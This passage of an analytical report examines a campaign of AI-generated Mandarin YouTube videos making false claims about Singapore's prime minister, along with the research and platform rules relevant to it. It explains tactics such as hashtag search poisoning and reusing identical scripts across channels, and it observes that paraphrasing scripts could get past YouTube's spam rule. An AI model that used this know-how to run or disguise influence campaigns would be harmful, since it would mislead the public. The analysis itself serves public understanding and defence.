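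The matching scripts probably came from a common source. Two people who separately ask a language model for a story about a feud in Singapore's cabinet might get similar plots, but they are very unlikely to get the same 5,000 characters. A single operator may have run several channels, a scriptwriter may have sold one script to several customers, or a channel owner may have copied it from a competitor's successful video.

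Reuse also makes the videos cheaper to produce. A script's owner can put it over parliamentary footage on one channel and give it to a presenter on another, and a viewer who sees both may take the second as confirmation of the first. But anyone who compares the scripts can identify the videos by their shared wording. Tung's comparison with spam is apt here, because filters can catch an identical message sent by many accounts, however convincing each copy looks.

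Viewers have less evidence to judge by. Chia reported that in December 2023, after a series of deepfake scams, experts advised Singaporeans to look for distorted images, speech that does not match the speaker's lips, and claims that are too good to be true. A voice-over on old television footage shows neither of the first two signs, because the images are real and the narrator never appears. It also lacks the third, because a story about a plot against the prime minister does not offer the viewer anything, unlike an investment with guaranteed returns.

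A single presenter gives viewers a little more to examine. If software generated the presenter, the mouth or hands may look wrong, but a real person reading a script would show no such flaws. Many Singaporeans have watched Wong speak for years and might notice if a fake of him had the wrong voice or manner, but they can't make that comparison with a stranger on a channel they have never seen before.

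Fawzi urged the government to teach people practical checks, including how to find a video's original footage. But someone who traced a clip of Wong in Parliament to its source would learn that the clip was genuine, and might then trust the narration more. The check helps only if the viewer also notices that the footage is old or comes from an unrelated event.

The ministry's advice to consult official sources works better for claims with a public record, such as whether Wong is still in office, than for stories about a secret feud, which the government would be expected to deny whether or not they were true. Ang warns that the makers of such videos can present an official correction as suppressing a "truth", especially when the correction is in English and the video was in Mandarin.

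## What CNA found in February 2026

CNA published its investigation by 25 February, about three weeks after Lianhe Zaobao first described the videos. CNA's reporters spent three weeks analysing nearly 300 videos from more than 30 YouTube channels. If they finished shortly before publication, they started within days of Zaobao's article, which may have prompted the work.

### The sample and the main figures

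All the videos were about Singapore. About 200 of them, or seven in ten, attacked Wong, and nearly 90 covered other subjects such as trade and foreign policy.

CNA reported in the South China Morning Post that the channels also targeted other world leaders. Malay Mail, The Online Citizen and Marketing-Interactive's *'Adequate' public media funding urged as AI disinformation rises* (2026) summarised the investigation without mentioning those leaders, so their readers could easily have thought the channels were set up to attack only one country.

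None of the three summaries explains how CNA found or chose the videos. They omit the search terms, the rule for deciding that a video attacked Wong, the names of the experts CNA consulted, and whether more than one person classified each video. CNA may have used sound methods, but nobody could repeat its work from these summaries.

The headline figure depends partly on what counts as an attack. Benjamin Ang of RSIS quotes two titles from the wider wave of videos, "Singapore is starting to bleed" and "The chaos in Singapore", and neither mentions Wong. A 20-minute video with such a title might blame him only in passing, so a lenient coder would count it as an attack when a strict one would not. If two coders disagreed about 30 videos, their figures would differ by ten percentage points. The figure is good evidence that most of the videos attacked Wong, but it is approximate.

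A margin of error like those in opinion polls would not apply here, because it requires a random sample and there is no complete list of these videos to draw one from. A random sample of 300 would have a margin of about five percentage points either way.

Duplicate videos also complicate the count. CNA found signs of coordination across at least ten channels, according to Marketing-Interactive. Some accounts were created minutes apart, and some channels uploaded videos simultaneously with identical scripts and visuals, so there were fewer scripts than videos. If ten channels each posted the same five scripts attacking Wong, for example, the result would be 50 videos but only five distinct scripts. Counting each of those scripts once would cut a set of 300 videos to 255 and the share attacking Wong from 70% to about 65%. Counting every video is still the better way to measure what a viewer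 might come across, but it exaggerates the variety of the material.

Some of the videos were deepfakes in the strict sense, showing an AI-generated likeness of Charlie Munger, the American investor and long-time business partner of Warren Buffett, rather than using only an anonymous voice-over. Munger died in November 2023, almost six months before Wong took office. He had publicly admired Lee Kuan Yew, which may have made him a believable commentator on Singapore to viewers who did not know he was dead.

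The South China Morning Post and the three outlets that summarised the investigation all relied on CNA, so they count as one source. Zaobao's report, Ang's commentary and the ministry's reply to Parliament independently support the outline of CNA's findings, but none of them includes a count, so CNA is the only source for the proportions.

### Search poisoning

Search poisoning is an abuse of search engine optimisation, the ordinary practice of choosing words that help a page or video appear higher in search results. News organisations do this every day, and a hashtag with Wong's name on a real report about him is normal. It becomes poisoning when people attach his name to many false videos to crowd the results.

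Suppose a Mandarin speaker in Singapore hears that something has happened to the prime minister and searches YouTube for his Chinese name, 黄循财. That day, five news organisations have each posted one Mandarin video about him, and ten other channels have each uploaded the same two false videos with the hashtags #黄循财 and #新加坡 ("Singapore"). If the speaker sorts the search results by upload date, 20 of the 25 new videos will be false.

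These numbers are hypothetical, and YouTube does not normally sort results by date. Its ranking also depends on how well a video fits the search, how viewers respond to it and, for news, how authoritative the source is. The share of false videos on the first page could therefore be well below 80%. Copies still help the people who make them, because each one is another chance to rank well, and the others remain if YouTube removes one.

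The tactic should work better on narrower searches. If the same viewer adds 下台 (*xiatai*, "step down") to Wong's name, most of the real reports drop out, because newsrooms rarely post videos about a resignation that is not happening. This leaves the false videos with little competition. People who have heard the rumour and want to check it are the most likely to type those words, so their search could lead them to more copies of the same story. The ministry's advice to check official sources works here only if people go to those sources directly instead of searching for them on YouTube.

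Because of the hashtags, someone who searches for 新加坡 (Singapore) while planning a holiday might also find a video about the country's collapse. CNA likewise said the hashtags draw in viewers who might not otherwise engage with such videos.

According to CNA, the videos targeted Chinese-language search results. An official who searched only in English might have seen very few of them, since a search for "Lawrence Wong" is less likely to return videos with Chinese titles.

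None of the summaries includes how high the videos ranked in search results. The hashtags are good evidence of what the uploaders were trying to do, but not of how well it worked. A researcher could have measured this by running the same searches every day from a new account and recording how many of the first 20 results were false. That is no longer possible for February because many of the videos are gone.

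### Wong's supposed removal

The false stories fall into three groups: Wong's loss of power, Singapore's economic decline, and Singapore's relations with the United States. The public record contradicts some much more clearly than others.

In the main story of the first group, Lee was about to remove Wong. Wong was still prime minister when CNA published its findings. He was also in office on 8 June, when he spoke about false content online (Ng, 2026, *PM Wong on population, AI-enabled disinformation*). He also discussed a possible cabinet reshuffle, according to the article's full headline. Lee kept his advisory post in the reshuffle that followed in July, and any plan he had in January to remove Wong had produced no visible result by then.

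The story also reverses the two men's formal powers, since Singapore's constitution lets a prime minister have a senior minister dismissed but not the other way round. A prime minister leaves office by resigning or by losing the confidence of most members of parliament, so Lee would have needed to turn the PAP's own members against Wong. A former leader might have enough influence to try, but Wong had led the party to 87 of the 97 elected seats in May 2025, and its members had little obvious reason to replace him eight months later.

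The public record shows that the predicted removal did not happen and that the videos announcing Wong's fall were false on the day they appeared. No public record could rule out private disagreements between any two politicians, including Wong and Lee.

One title, reported by The Online Citizen, called Wong the "shortest-serving PM". This was literally true, since by late February 2026 he had served for 21 months, while each of his three predecessors had served for more than 13 years. But the title falsely suggested that his time in office had ended. Such wording can mislead even viewers who check the facts, because the lengths of the four premierships support it.

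### The Hainan port and the departing companies

Other videos described economic collapse. In one version, a port in Hainan, an island province in southern China, was taking Singapore's trade. China began running the whole island as a separate customs zone in December 2025, around the time the videos surfaced, so the makers may have based the story on a real event.

The port of Singapore handled a record 44.66 million containers in 2025 and remained the world's second-busiest container port, according to Malay Mail, citing CNA's report. The figure is in twenty-foot units, so a forty-foot container counts as two. The total for 2024 was about 41.1 million, so traffic grew by almost 9% in 2025, contrary to claims that the port was losing traffic that year.

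The figure shows that Singapore's port was not already in decline. It does not rule out future losses, since a new rival would need years to persuade shipping lines to change their routes. A sudden shift is unlikely, though, because most containers that pass through Singapore are bound for other places, and the port lies on the main sea route between Europe and East Asia, so a ship going from Rotterdam to Shanghai passes it anyway.

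A second economic story alleged a "mass exodus" of Fortune 500 companies, the largest American companies by revenue. The container figure refutes the story about Hainan but has almost no bearing on this one. Most of the cargo belongs to firms elsewhere, so a port can have a record year while companies close their offices in the same city. The Online Citizen is therefore wrong to write that the figure "directly contradicts" the claim of an exodus.

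A count of regional headquarters, or of jobs at American companies, before and after the alleged departure would be better evidence, but none of the summaries of CNA's report gives one. MDDI called the storylines "entirely made-up" but did not address the companies separately, and the government is not a neutral judge of its own economic record. But the claim is very implausible. Most large American companies are listed on stock exchanges and have to tell investors about major changes to their business. If dozens had left one of Asia's main financial centres within months, the business press would have reported it widely. Google's parent company, a Fortune 500 company, still has its Asia-Pacific headquarters in Singapore.

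Individual companies do move staff out of Singapore, often because of its costs. A video could present one such case as the start of an exodus. A viewer who looked it up would find a true report about one company and might then believe the claim of an exodus too.

### An American pawn and a traitor to America

The third group of stories concerned foreign policy. Some videos accused Singapore of being an American pawn, while others contradicted this with made-up stories in which it betrayed the United States.

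Singapore's conduct fits neither account. It has let American forces use its air and naval bases since 1990, under an agreement that Lee and Donald Trump extended in 2019 to run until 2035. That is hard to reconcile with betrayal. Wong criticised the American tariffs of April 2025 in Parliament, where he said this was not how one treats a friend. An obedient client would probably have kept quiet. Singapore has also kept up close trade with China throughout.

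"Pawn" is partly a matter of opinion, however. Someone who thinks that any country hosting American forces has given up its independence can describe Singapore that way without getting any facts wrong. That opinion also appears in honest commentary in several countries. A claim of betrayal, by contrast, requires an event, such as a broken promise, a leaked secret or a secret deal. Malay Mail describes the betrayals as fabricated but does not say what any of them involved, so readers cannot check them individually.

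The summaries do not include a breakdown by channel, so it is unclear whether the same channels told both stories, though CNA's reporters presumably had the data to check. If one channel called Singapore both a pawn and a traitor, the people running it would seem not to care which story viewers believed. If the stories ran on separate channels, they might have been meant for different audiences.

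Several of the titles make no claim that can be checked. "Singapore is starting to bleed", for example, gives no event, date or number. Ang calls such content "sensational and misleading", which is more cautious than the ministry's "entirely made-up". His wording is more accurate for a title like this one, although the video's narration may well have contained falsehoods.

### How far the sample reaches

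CNA's sample included only videos about Singapore, so its figures do not measure how much of the channels' output concerned Singapore. Every channel in the sample had at least one video about Singapore because of how the sample was chosen. A reporter who collected Mandarin videos about Japan's prime minister might have found some of the same channels and concluded that Japan was the target.

A rough calculation suggests that the Singapore videos could have been a small part of the channels' output. Nearly 300 videos on more than 30 channels over three months is about three per channel each month. The InVideo network described earlier typically produced about two videos a day on each channel, or 60 a month. If the channels in CNA's sample had kept up that pace, only about one video in 18 would have been about Singapore.

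That estimate relies on a production rate taken from elsewhere, and it would be far too low if the channels lasted only a week or two. A channel that posted ten videos about Singapore and two about other countries before closing would have been mainly about Singapore. Settling this would require the full list of each channel's uploads, with dates. Without that list, it is fair to describe the sample as channels that attacked Singapore, but saying they were created for that purpose is a guess.

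Some clips and channels also vanished while new ones appeared, and CNA acknowledged that this made the true scale hard to determine. The count of 300 excludes videos removed before the reporters could find them, so it probably understates how many were uploaded. However, if an operator re-uploaded a deleted video to a new channel, CNA may have counted it twice.

Deletions could also distort the mix of stories. Viewers may have been quicker to report a video announcing the prime minister's fall than one about shipping. If YouTube removed the reported videos first, the original share of attacks on Wong would have been higher than seven in ten. The operators could have had the opposite effect by deleting videos that attracted few views. Nothing published shows which effect was larger.

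Comparing two independent lists of channels would give a better idea of the total, a method ecologists use to count animals. If CNA had found 30 channels and Ang's team 20, with ten on both lists, CNA would have found half of the channels on the team's list. If it had also found half of all channels, the total would be about 60. That assumption is doubtful, because two teams that search for the same words will tend to find the same prominent channels and miss the same obscure ones, which makes the estimate too low. Ang's commentary does not list or count the channels his team examined, so it doesn't provide enough information for even this rough comparison.

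CNA described the videos together as one of the largest and most persistent public campaigns against Singapore in recent years. This is partly supported by the fact that the videos far outnumbered the posts in the Guo campaign, but that campaign used about three times as many accounts as there were channels in CNA's sample. Calling the videos a campaign also assumes that the channels were connected, and CNA's evidence of coordination covers at least ten of the more than 30. If the rest were unconnected imitators, the largest single campaign in the sample would be smaller than the headline figure.

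The Online Citizen mistakenly gave the start date as late 2024, probably because it misread "late last year", a phrase that both the South China Morning Post and Malay Mail used in February 2026 to mean late 2025. Publishing 300 videos in about three months works out to roughly 100 a month, compared with only 20 a month over 15 months.

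## How many people watched, and whether they believed it

The Mandarin videos drew "millions of views" between late 2025 and February 2026, according to CNA. Some of those views may have come from bots, or from people who live far from Singapore or didn't believe the story. There is less evidence about who watched than about the number of views, and less still about whether viewers believed the videos. No published study has measured the videos' effect on viewers' beliefs.

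### From counted views to viewers in Singapore

In the version of CNA's report carried by the South China Morning Post, experts warned that bot traffic or automation could account for the views. Malay Mail repeated the view count without the warning. Nobody has published an estimate of what share of the views was automated.

People who run such channels have a reason to buy automated views, since a high count makes an unknown channel look popular. YouTube tries to remove these views from its public counts, but the counts may still include some.

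"Millions" of views could mean two million or nine million. Suppose 300 videos drew 3 million views, an average of 10,000 each. If bots produced half of those, humans account for 1.5 million views, or 5,000 per video. Someone who watches several videos is counted several times, so the table assumes that each person watched five. It also assumes that one viewer in ten was in Singapore. All of its figures are illustrative.

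| Automated share of views | Human views per video | Human views in total | People | People in Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 3 million | 600,000 | 60,000 |
| Half | 5,000 | 1.5 million | 300,000 | 30,000 |
| Nine in ten | 1,000 | 300,000 | 60,000 | 6,000 |

Singapore has about 6 million people, so these cases range from about 1% to 0.1% of the population. Different assumptions would change the results a lot. For example, if each person watched only one video, every figure in the last two columns would be five times higher.

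An average can also hide how unevenly the views were distributed. If ten of the 300 videos had 200,000 views each, the other 290 would share the remaining million, an average of about 3,400 each. Most of the videos would then have had little effect, and analysing the ten most-watched would be more useful than counting all 300.

CNA's later investigations suggest that 10,000 views a video is a reasonable order of magnitude, though perhaps high. In July 2026 CNA found about 500 TikTok videos with false or misleading claims about Singapore or Malaysia. They had more than 3 million views in total, or roughly 6,000 each. The same month, CNA's *Some 260 fake Jack Ma videos spreading falsehoods about Singapore on YouTube* (2026) reported more than 1 million views, or nearly 4,000 each. Bots may have inflated these totals too.

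The one-in-ten figure for Singapore is the least certain part of the table. Hashtags with Wong's name should attract people who follow Singaporean politics, many of whom live in Singapore. But the subtitles were in traditional characters, and Mandarin speakers in Taiwan, Malaysia and elsewhere far outnumber those in Singapore. YouTube and the channel owners can see which countries the views come from, but the public cannot.

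There is also little evidence about Singaporean audiences for other campaigns. Zachariah (2026), in *Disinformation campaigns out of China*, wrote that inflammatory posts by independent creators in China had "gained some traction" on platforms in Singapore. So some people there saw such material, but those posts were separate from the videos CNA studied in February.

View counts can also miss part of an audience, such as people who hear the resignation story from a relative or read it in a chat group. Some of the viewers who are counted may have left after a few seconds, or watched to laugh at the video or report it.

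### Whether residents would see through the stories

In March 2026 MDDI told Parliament that it "would be clear to Singaporeans, and those who live here" that the storylines were made up. The ministry cited no survey or other evidence for this.

This has some support from Anthony Tung, who told Lianhe Zaobao a month earlier that he thought most Singaporeans were educated enough to see through such stories, according to a summary by NUS Computing. Unlike foreign viewers, residents also see Wong in the news most days, so a video announcing his fall contradicts something they already know.

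Tung was speaking of most citizens, however, and the people who watched these videos were not a cross-section of the country, so a high national average for education is weak evidence about them. He expected the videos to appeal more to people with anti-establishment leanings. Benjamin Ang of RSIS argues that fact-checkers greatly under-serve residents who get their news mainly in Mandarin, Malay or Tamil, and that English corrections may never reach them. If he is right, the residents most likely to find the videos were also among the least likely to see a rebuttal.

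A government survey gives another reason for doubt. *CSA's 2024 Cybersecurity Public Awareness Survey* (2025), from the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, polled 1,050 people aged 15 and over. About 78% were confident they could identify deepfakes, but only 25% could tell the fake videos from the genuine ones when the agency tested them. Josephine Teo, the minister responsible for MDDI, cited the one-in-four result in a speech in July 2025, according to Lingua Sinica's *Unsuspecting Singapore*. Her ministry, which manages the agency, therefore knew of this evidence when it expressed confidence in residents' judgement eight months later.

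The 25% figure is not as bad as it looks, because respondents had to identify both fake and genuine videos correctly. If the test consisted of one of each, someone guessing at random would pass 25% of the time. Someone who called every video fake would fail, even though they would never be fooled by a deepfake.

Answers to the survey's questions on phishing, or scam messages that pose as coming from a trusted organisation, suggest that excessive suspicion is common. While 66% of respondents identified all the phishing content, only 13% also identified all the legitimate content. So more than half caught every phishing attempt but wrongly rejected at least one genuine item. If people made similar mistakes with the videos, many who failed the deepfake test may still have recognised the fakes. That would help the government's case against the false videos, but people who distrust genuine footage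 may also distrust a genuine denial from the prime minister.

An older survey, run by the polling company Ipsos in 2018, tested stories instead of faces, which is closer to the problem here. It found that four in five Singaporeans were confident they could spot fake news, but about 90% took at least one of five fake headlines for real, according to Mashable's *Think you can spot a deepfake?* Getting all five right is also a demanding standard. Someone with a 37% chance of believing each headline would reject most fake headlines but still believe at least one of five about 90% of the time. A 37% error rate would still be hard to reconcile with the claim that invented stories are obvious to everyone.

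The direct way to test the ministry's premise would be to ask residents, in a Mandarin survey, whether they had heard that Wong was about to resign, where they had heard it and whether they believed it. The survey would also need to include true stories and made-up ones that nobody had circulated, to allow for people who say yes to everything.

### Why spotting a fake is not the same as rejecting it

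Viewers recognise a deepfake by looking for faults in a face or voice, but to reject a false story they need to know something about the subject or be willing to check. The TikTok clip with the Thai soundtrack paired an AI-generated portrait of Wong with a correct caption, so a viewer who spotted the fake portrait could have wrongly dismissed the news. Most of the Mandarin videos did the opposite, putting false narration over images that were often real.

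Many viewers probably also know that the voice is synthetic and don't mind. Navigation apps and honest news channels use computer-generated speech too, so a synthetic voice doesn't mean that a video is false. Tung made a related point to CNA in July 2026 about the fake Jack Ma videos. He said that "detection does not equal rejection" when explaining why people keep watching material they half suspect is synthetic, according to NUS Computing's summary, *Some 260 fake Jack Ma videos spreading falsehoods about Singapore on YouTube*.

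By then his emphasis had changed. In February he had stressed citizens' discernment. According to NUS Computing's *Jack Ma spreading misinformation, or is he?*, on 31 July he described a "flood of misinformation" and said his group was no longer trying to stop it but was building a "safety jacket" for users. Both views can be right, since many people can believe a story even if most see through it.

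Knowing that a message is AI-generated does not necessarily lead people to reject it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes an experiment in which people read AI-written messages about public policies, and some were told that an AI was the author. The messages moved views of the policies by an average of 9.74 percentage points. Of the participants who saw a label naming an AI or a human author, 94.6% believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on persuasion, judgements of accuracy or willingness to share. Labels might do more against the Wong videos, because a policy argument can be good whoever wrote it, while the credibility of a report of a secret plot depends much more on its source.

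Deepfakes that present false testimony are a closer match. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) ran three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, for *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. They showed people a deepfake in which someone seemed to confess to a crime or a moral transgression, and warned some of them beforehand that it was fake. As the title indicates, the video still influenced people despite the warning.

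*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* reports two further experiments, which used a video of a witness making an accusation. A specific warning made people more likely to think the video was fake but only partly reduced its effect on their judgement of guilt. The deepfake also produced higher guilt scores when the witness had an Indian accent than when she or he had a standard British one. The researchers suggest that people may detect fakes better in a familiar accent. If so, Singaporeans might notice foreign pronunciation or vocabulary in a Mandarin narration that viewers elsewhere would miss.

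These participants knew only what the experimenters had told them about the person on screen. Residents of Singapore know a lot about Wong, so a warning should work better for them. It may work less well for a foreign viewer who has never heard of him.

*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of comments on posts about Sudan, found that opposition to deepfakes often came from political disagreement rather than an ability to detect AI, and warns that the public's apparent resistance is a misleading sign of safety. People who comment are an unusual minority of viewers, but the finding bears on the Wong videos because a PAP supporter may dismiss the resignation story, and an opponent of the party may accept it, without either of them checking it.

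### What research on persuasion implies

Experiments on AI persuasion usually find large effects when researchers arrange for people to pay attention. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how much of the effect remains without that arrangement. They built a chatbot, let American voters use it for four weeks, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For eight weeks, the first group's chatbot slipped in arguments against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, when the conversation allowed. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them finished with a single conversation openly meant to change their minds.

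The eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about a basic income of US$1,500 a month, these effects correspond to about 1 percentage point for the stealth persuasion and 21 for the open conversation.

Much of the difference arose because many people in the stealth group never saw basic income mentioned. After five weeks, only a third of the group had been in a conversation that mentioned it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, but 40% of the group still never saw a mention. If the effect fell entirely on the 60% who saw one, it was about 0.057 standard deviations for them, still only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation.

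Like the stealth chatbot, a YouTube video has to reach people who are going about their own business, and most residents of Singapore probably never came across one of the Wong videos. But someone who searches for news of his resignation and watches for 20 minutes gets a sustained, one-sided account, as in the open conversation. Unlike the videos, the chatbot could answer objections, and it argued about a policy instead of reporting an invented event. The experiment makes a broad shift in Singaporean opinion look unlikely, but it is weaker evidence that the few people who went looking for the story were unaffected.

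Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that AI persuasion had sizeable effects on behaviour, but found no evidence that these were correlated with its effects on attitudes. A survey that found less trust in Wong among viewers would therefore be a poor guide to whether they would vote differently, and finding no change in trust would not rule out an effect on behaviour.

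Most persuasion experiments use material that researchers wrote. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) instead studied DC Weekly, a real website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023, the site mostly copied articles from other sites with small edits. It then began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite them, and left traces of its instructions to the model in the published text. The study covered 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch to GPT-3, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in the busier part of the period before.

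To test whether quality suffered, the researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from before the change and ten from after it. Articles from both periods substantially increased readers' agreement with their main argument. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

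The result supports the view that AI lets propagandists publish more without making each item less convincing. That probably holds for Mandarin scripts as well, since current models write far better than GPT-3 did. But the survey showed articles to paid participants, so it could not measure whether anyone would have found them. One of the site's invented stories, that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, did spread widely, and members of the US Congress repeated it. The public reports on the Wong videos describe nothing comparable. A campaign can also publish more without finding an audience. CyberScoop's *Russian AI-generated propaganda struggles to find an audience* reported this of a long-running Kremlin campaign that had begun making fake news sites with AI.

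Repetition across many copies may also have made the Wong stories more believable. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. People take in a familiar claim more easily, and they tend to mistake that ease for a sign of truth. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (Dash, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect with 1,200 participants and posts from two American disinformation campaigns, one about the 2020 election and one about Covid-19. Some participants saw the same message repeated word for word, others saw versions that ChatGPT had paraphrased, and a control group saw unrelated posts.

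Neither identical nor paraphrased posts significantly increased belief overall. Paraphrased posts raised belief in the exact claim by 0.13 points on a six-point scale, which could have been chance. The increase was greater among Republicans than Democrats. Paraphrased posts did make people think more of the public accepted the campaign's broader story, especially people less familiar with the topic. Identical posts had no significant effect on this impression, and they made people less willing to share.

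Identical scripts are in theory a weaker method than paraphrased ones, but a viewer is less likely to notice a repeated script in two 20-minute videos with different presenters than in a column of short posts, so the copies may have worked more like paraphrases. Repetition also has its strongest effect on claims whose truth is unclear. The American participants mostly disbelieved the claims from the start, whereas few people outside Singapore know how its cabinet members get on. A page of search results with ten titles about Wong's fall could give them the impression that the story is common knowledge, even if they watch none of the videos.

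### The OECD monitor's classification

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, keeps an online monitor of harmful events involving AI. Its entry on the videos, *AI-Generated Disinformation Campaign Targets Singapore's Prime Minister*, classifies them as an "incident", which means that harm has occurred, rather than a "hazard", which means that harm is only possible. The stated reason is that a campaign this large and long-running, with millions of views, amounts to "realized harm".

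The page labels that explanation as AI-generated and carries a notice that its contents do not represent the official views of the OECD or its members. Citing the entry as an OECD finding that the videos harmed Singapore therefore misrepresents it.

The entry's reasoning is also weak. The OECD, as quoted by beSpacific, defines an incident as an event in which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" a harm, such as injury, a violation of rights or harm to communities. Millions of views would show at most that many people were exposed to the videos. The entry leaves out the experts' warning about bots and cites no evidence that anyone believed the stories or acted on them.

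The monitor's method does not correct for this. Software classifies each news article about an event, and the event takes the most common label, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. That works when reporters have investigated independently. The coverage of this case relied heavily on CNA, so several articles could repeat a single claim and each count towards the same label.

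A better argument for calling the videos an incident is that false videos make accurate news harder to find when they crowd the search results for a prime minister's name. That could count as harm to a community even if nobody is fooled. To make that case, the monitor would need evidence of how high the videos ranked in searches from Singapore, which total views don't show.

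## What YouTube removed and why the government issued no correction order

YouTube had closed some of the channels by the time CNA published its findings in February 2026. The government issued no order under POFMA, Singapore's main law on online falsehoods, and in March it gave YouTube's removals as one of its reasons. Similar videos had reappeared by then.

### The removals and the replacements

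A YouTube spokesperson told CNA that the company does not allow "spam, scams, or other deceptive practices" and had terminated the flagged channels, according to Malay Mail. The spokesperson did not say how many. CNA's sample covered more than 30 channels, but it is unclear whether anyone had flagged all of them.

The Online Citizen reported that Google, YouTube's owner, terminated "several" accounts within 12 hours of hearing about them, but gave no source for the 12-hour figure. The first videos had surfaced in late 2025, so some may have been online for two months or more before anyone complained, even if Google then acted quickly.

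The spokesperson's wording closely follows YouTube's *Spam, deceptive practices and scams policies*, an earlier version of the company's spam rule. That version bans posting the same content repeatedly across one or more channels, as well as "auto-generated content that computers post without regard for quality or viewer experience". The identical uploads CNA found on some channels fit the ban on repeated content well.

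The same rule bans misleading titles, but only those that announce a news event the video doesn't address. If a title says that Wong has "fallen from power" and the narrator spends 20 minutes describing his fall, the title doesn't break this part of the rule, even though none of it happened.

The current version, YouTube's *Spam Policy*, classifies automated mass production as spam in its own right. It gives the example of channels that reuse the same music and repetitive AI imagery in videos narrated from AI-generated scripts, which is close to the Wong videos. The policy also covers coordinated networks of channels.

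YouTube can enforce either version of the spam rule without deciding whether a story is true. A moderator who knows nothing about Singapore's cabinet can still see that ten videos are identical. But someone who uploaded one false video a week to a single channel, with a new script and new pictures each time, might not break the rule.

New videos surfaced "swiftly" after some clips and channels disappeared, according to CNA's report in the South China Morning Post. YouTube's *Channel or account terminations* says the owner of a terminated channel may not use or create any other channel, or use someone else's to get around the ban. To enforce this, YouTube has to recognise when a new account belongs to a banned owner. It can see sign-in records that outsiders cannot, but it has not said publicly whether the replacement channels belonged to the people it had banned or to imitators.

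### Labels, advertising income and face matching

YouTube has three other measures against AI content, but most of them would miss a synthetic voice over old footage.

YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* requires uploaders to disclose realistic AI content that makes a real person appear to say or do something they did not, alters footage of a real event or place, or shows a realistic scene that never occurred. They do not have to disclose that AI wrote the script, title or captions. Its examples of what does and does not need disclosure don't include a computer-generated narrator who imitates nobody. The earlier version, *Disclosing use of altered or synthetic content*, lists cloning someone else's voice among the things to disclose, but that does not cover an invented voice. A false story read over unaltered footage of Parliament therefore probably would not need a label, though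 the videos with the AI-generated likeness of Charlie Munger clearly did.

Uploaders who want to deceive people are unlikely to label their own videos. YouTube can add a label if its systems detect AI or if the file contains C2PA metadata, a standard record of how a file was made. In most cases the uploader can remove a label based on detection alone by declaring that the video does not need it. YouTube may remove content or cut off advertising income if an uploader repeatedly fails to disclose AI use. The label itself does not limit a video's audience or earnings.

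The rules on advertising income fit these videos better. YouTube doesn't pay for "inauthentic content", the term it has used since July 2025 for mass-produced or repetitive videos. Examples include slideshows with little commentary and AI videos made from generic templates without the creator's own insight. If a channel breaks this rule, YouTube can stop paying the whole channel and may withhold money already earned. Reviewers can't watch everything, so they may concentrate on a channel's main theme, its newest and most-viewed videos, and its titles and descriptions.

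A separate, more permissive income rule allows channels to earn money from other creators' footage if they edit it and add "a storyline and commentary". An invented plot against the prime minister is a storyline, so a video could pass this test because of its false narration, but it would still have to pass the test for mass production.

In July 2026 YouTube reworded its rules on inauthentic content. One new category covers AI personas that pose as human experts and advise viewers on health, law, finance or politics, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can’t monetize “generic or repetitive content”* (2026). Another includes deceptive imagery or narratives, such as realistic visuals that falsely convince viewers a celebrity has died. Among the Wong videos, the closest match would be one with an AI presenter posing as a political analyst. A video with only an anonymous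 voice-over has no such persona, but it could still count as templated content.

TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026) described the change as a tightening and noted that it did not ban AI videos. Tubefilter reported that YouTube had not changed the rules, only explained them more clearly. If so, most of these videos were already ineligible for advertising income in February. Ineligibility would matter only to operators who wanted that income, and nobody has reported whether the channels earned any.

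YouTube also has a tool that looks for people's faces in AI-generated videos. On 10 March 2026, two weeks after CNA's report, it opened the tool to a pilot group of government officials, candidates and journalists, according to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026). YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* explains that participants who have verified their identity can review any video the tool matches to them and ask YouTube to remove it. YouTube may refuse, because it protects parody and satire about political leaders. eWeek's *YouTube Expands AI Likeness Detection to Celebrities* reported that the number of removals was still "very small" when YouTube later extended the tool to celebrities.

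Even if Wong enrolled, the tool would not help against a voice-over on genuine footage, because his face in the video is unaltered. It would be better suited to the fake Jack Ma videos that CNA found in July, if Ma enrolled.

| YouTube measure | Synthetic voice over old footage | AI likeness of Charlie Munger | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam rule | Covered if mass-produced or repeated across channels | Covered on the same condition | Removal of videos or closure of the channel |
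| AI disclosure | Probably not covered if the footage is unaltered | Covered | A label, with penalties for repeated failures |
| Advertising rules | Covered if templated or repetitive | Covered if templated, or if the fake Munger gives advice on finance or politics | Loss of income for the whole channel |
| Likeness detection | Not covered | Unlikely, because participants must verify their identity | Possible removal after a request |

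Of the four rules, only the spam rule could have removed the typical Wong video without depending on a false label declaration or a copied face. It works best against careless operators, because using AI to paraphrase each script and choose different footage would cost very little more and would eliminate the most obvious evidence of spam.

### The questions in Parliament

On 2 March 2026, during the debate on MDDI's budget, Fadli Fawzi of the opposition Workers' Party asked why the government had not used POFMA against the people behind the videos. Fawzi welcomed the ministry's earlier statement to Lianhe Zaobao but doubted that public education and appeals for caution were enough, and he did not think POFMA would be enough either. Most of his questions were about teaching media literacy over the long term, especially to older people. He also asked whether AI could help flag suspicious content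 at scale.

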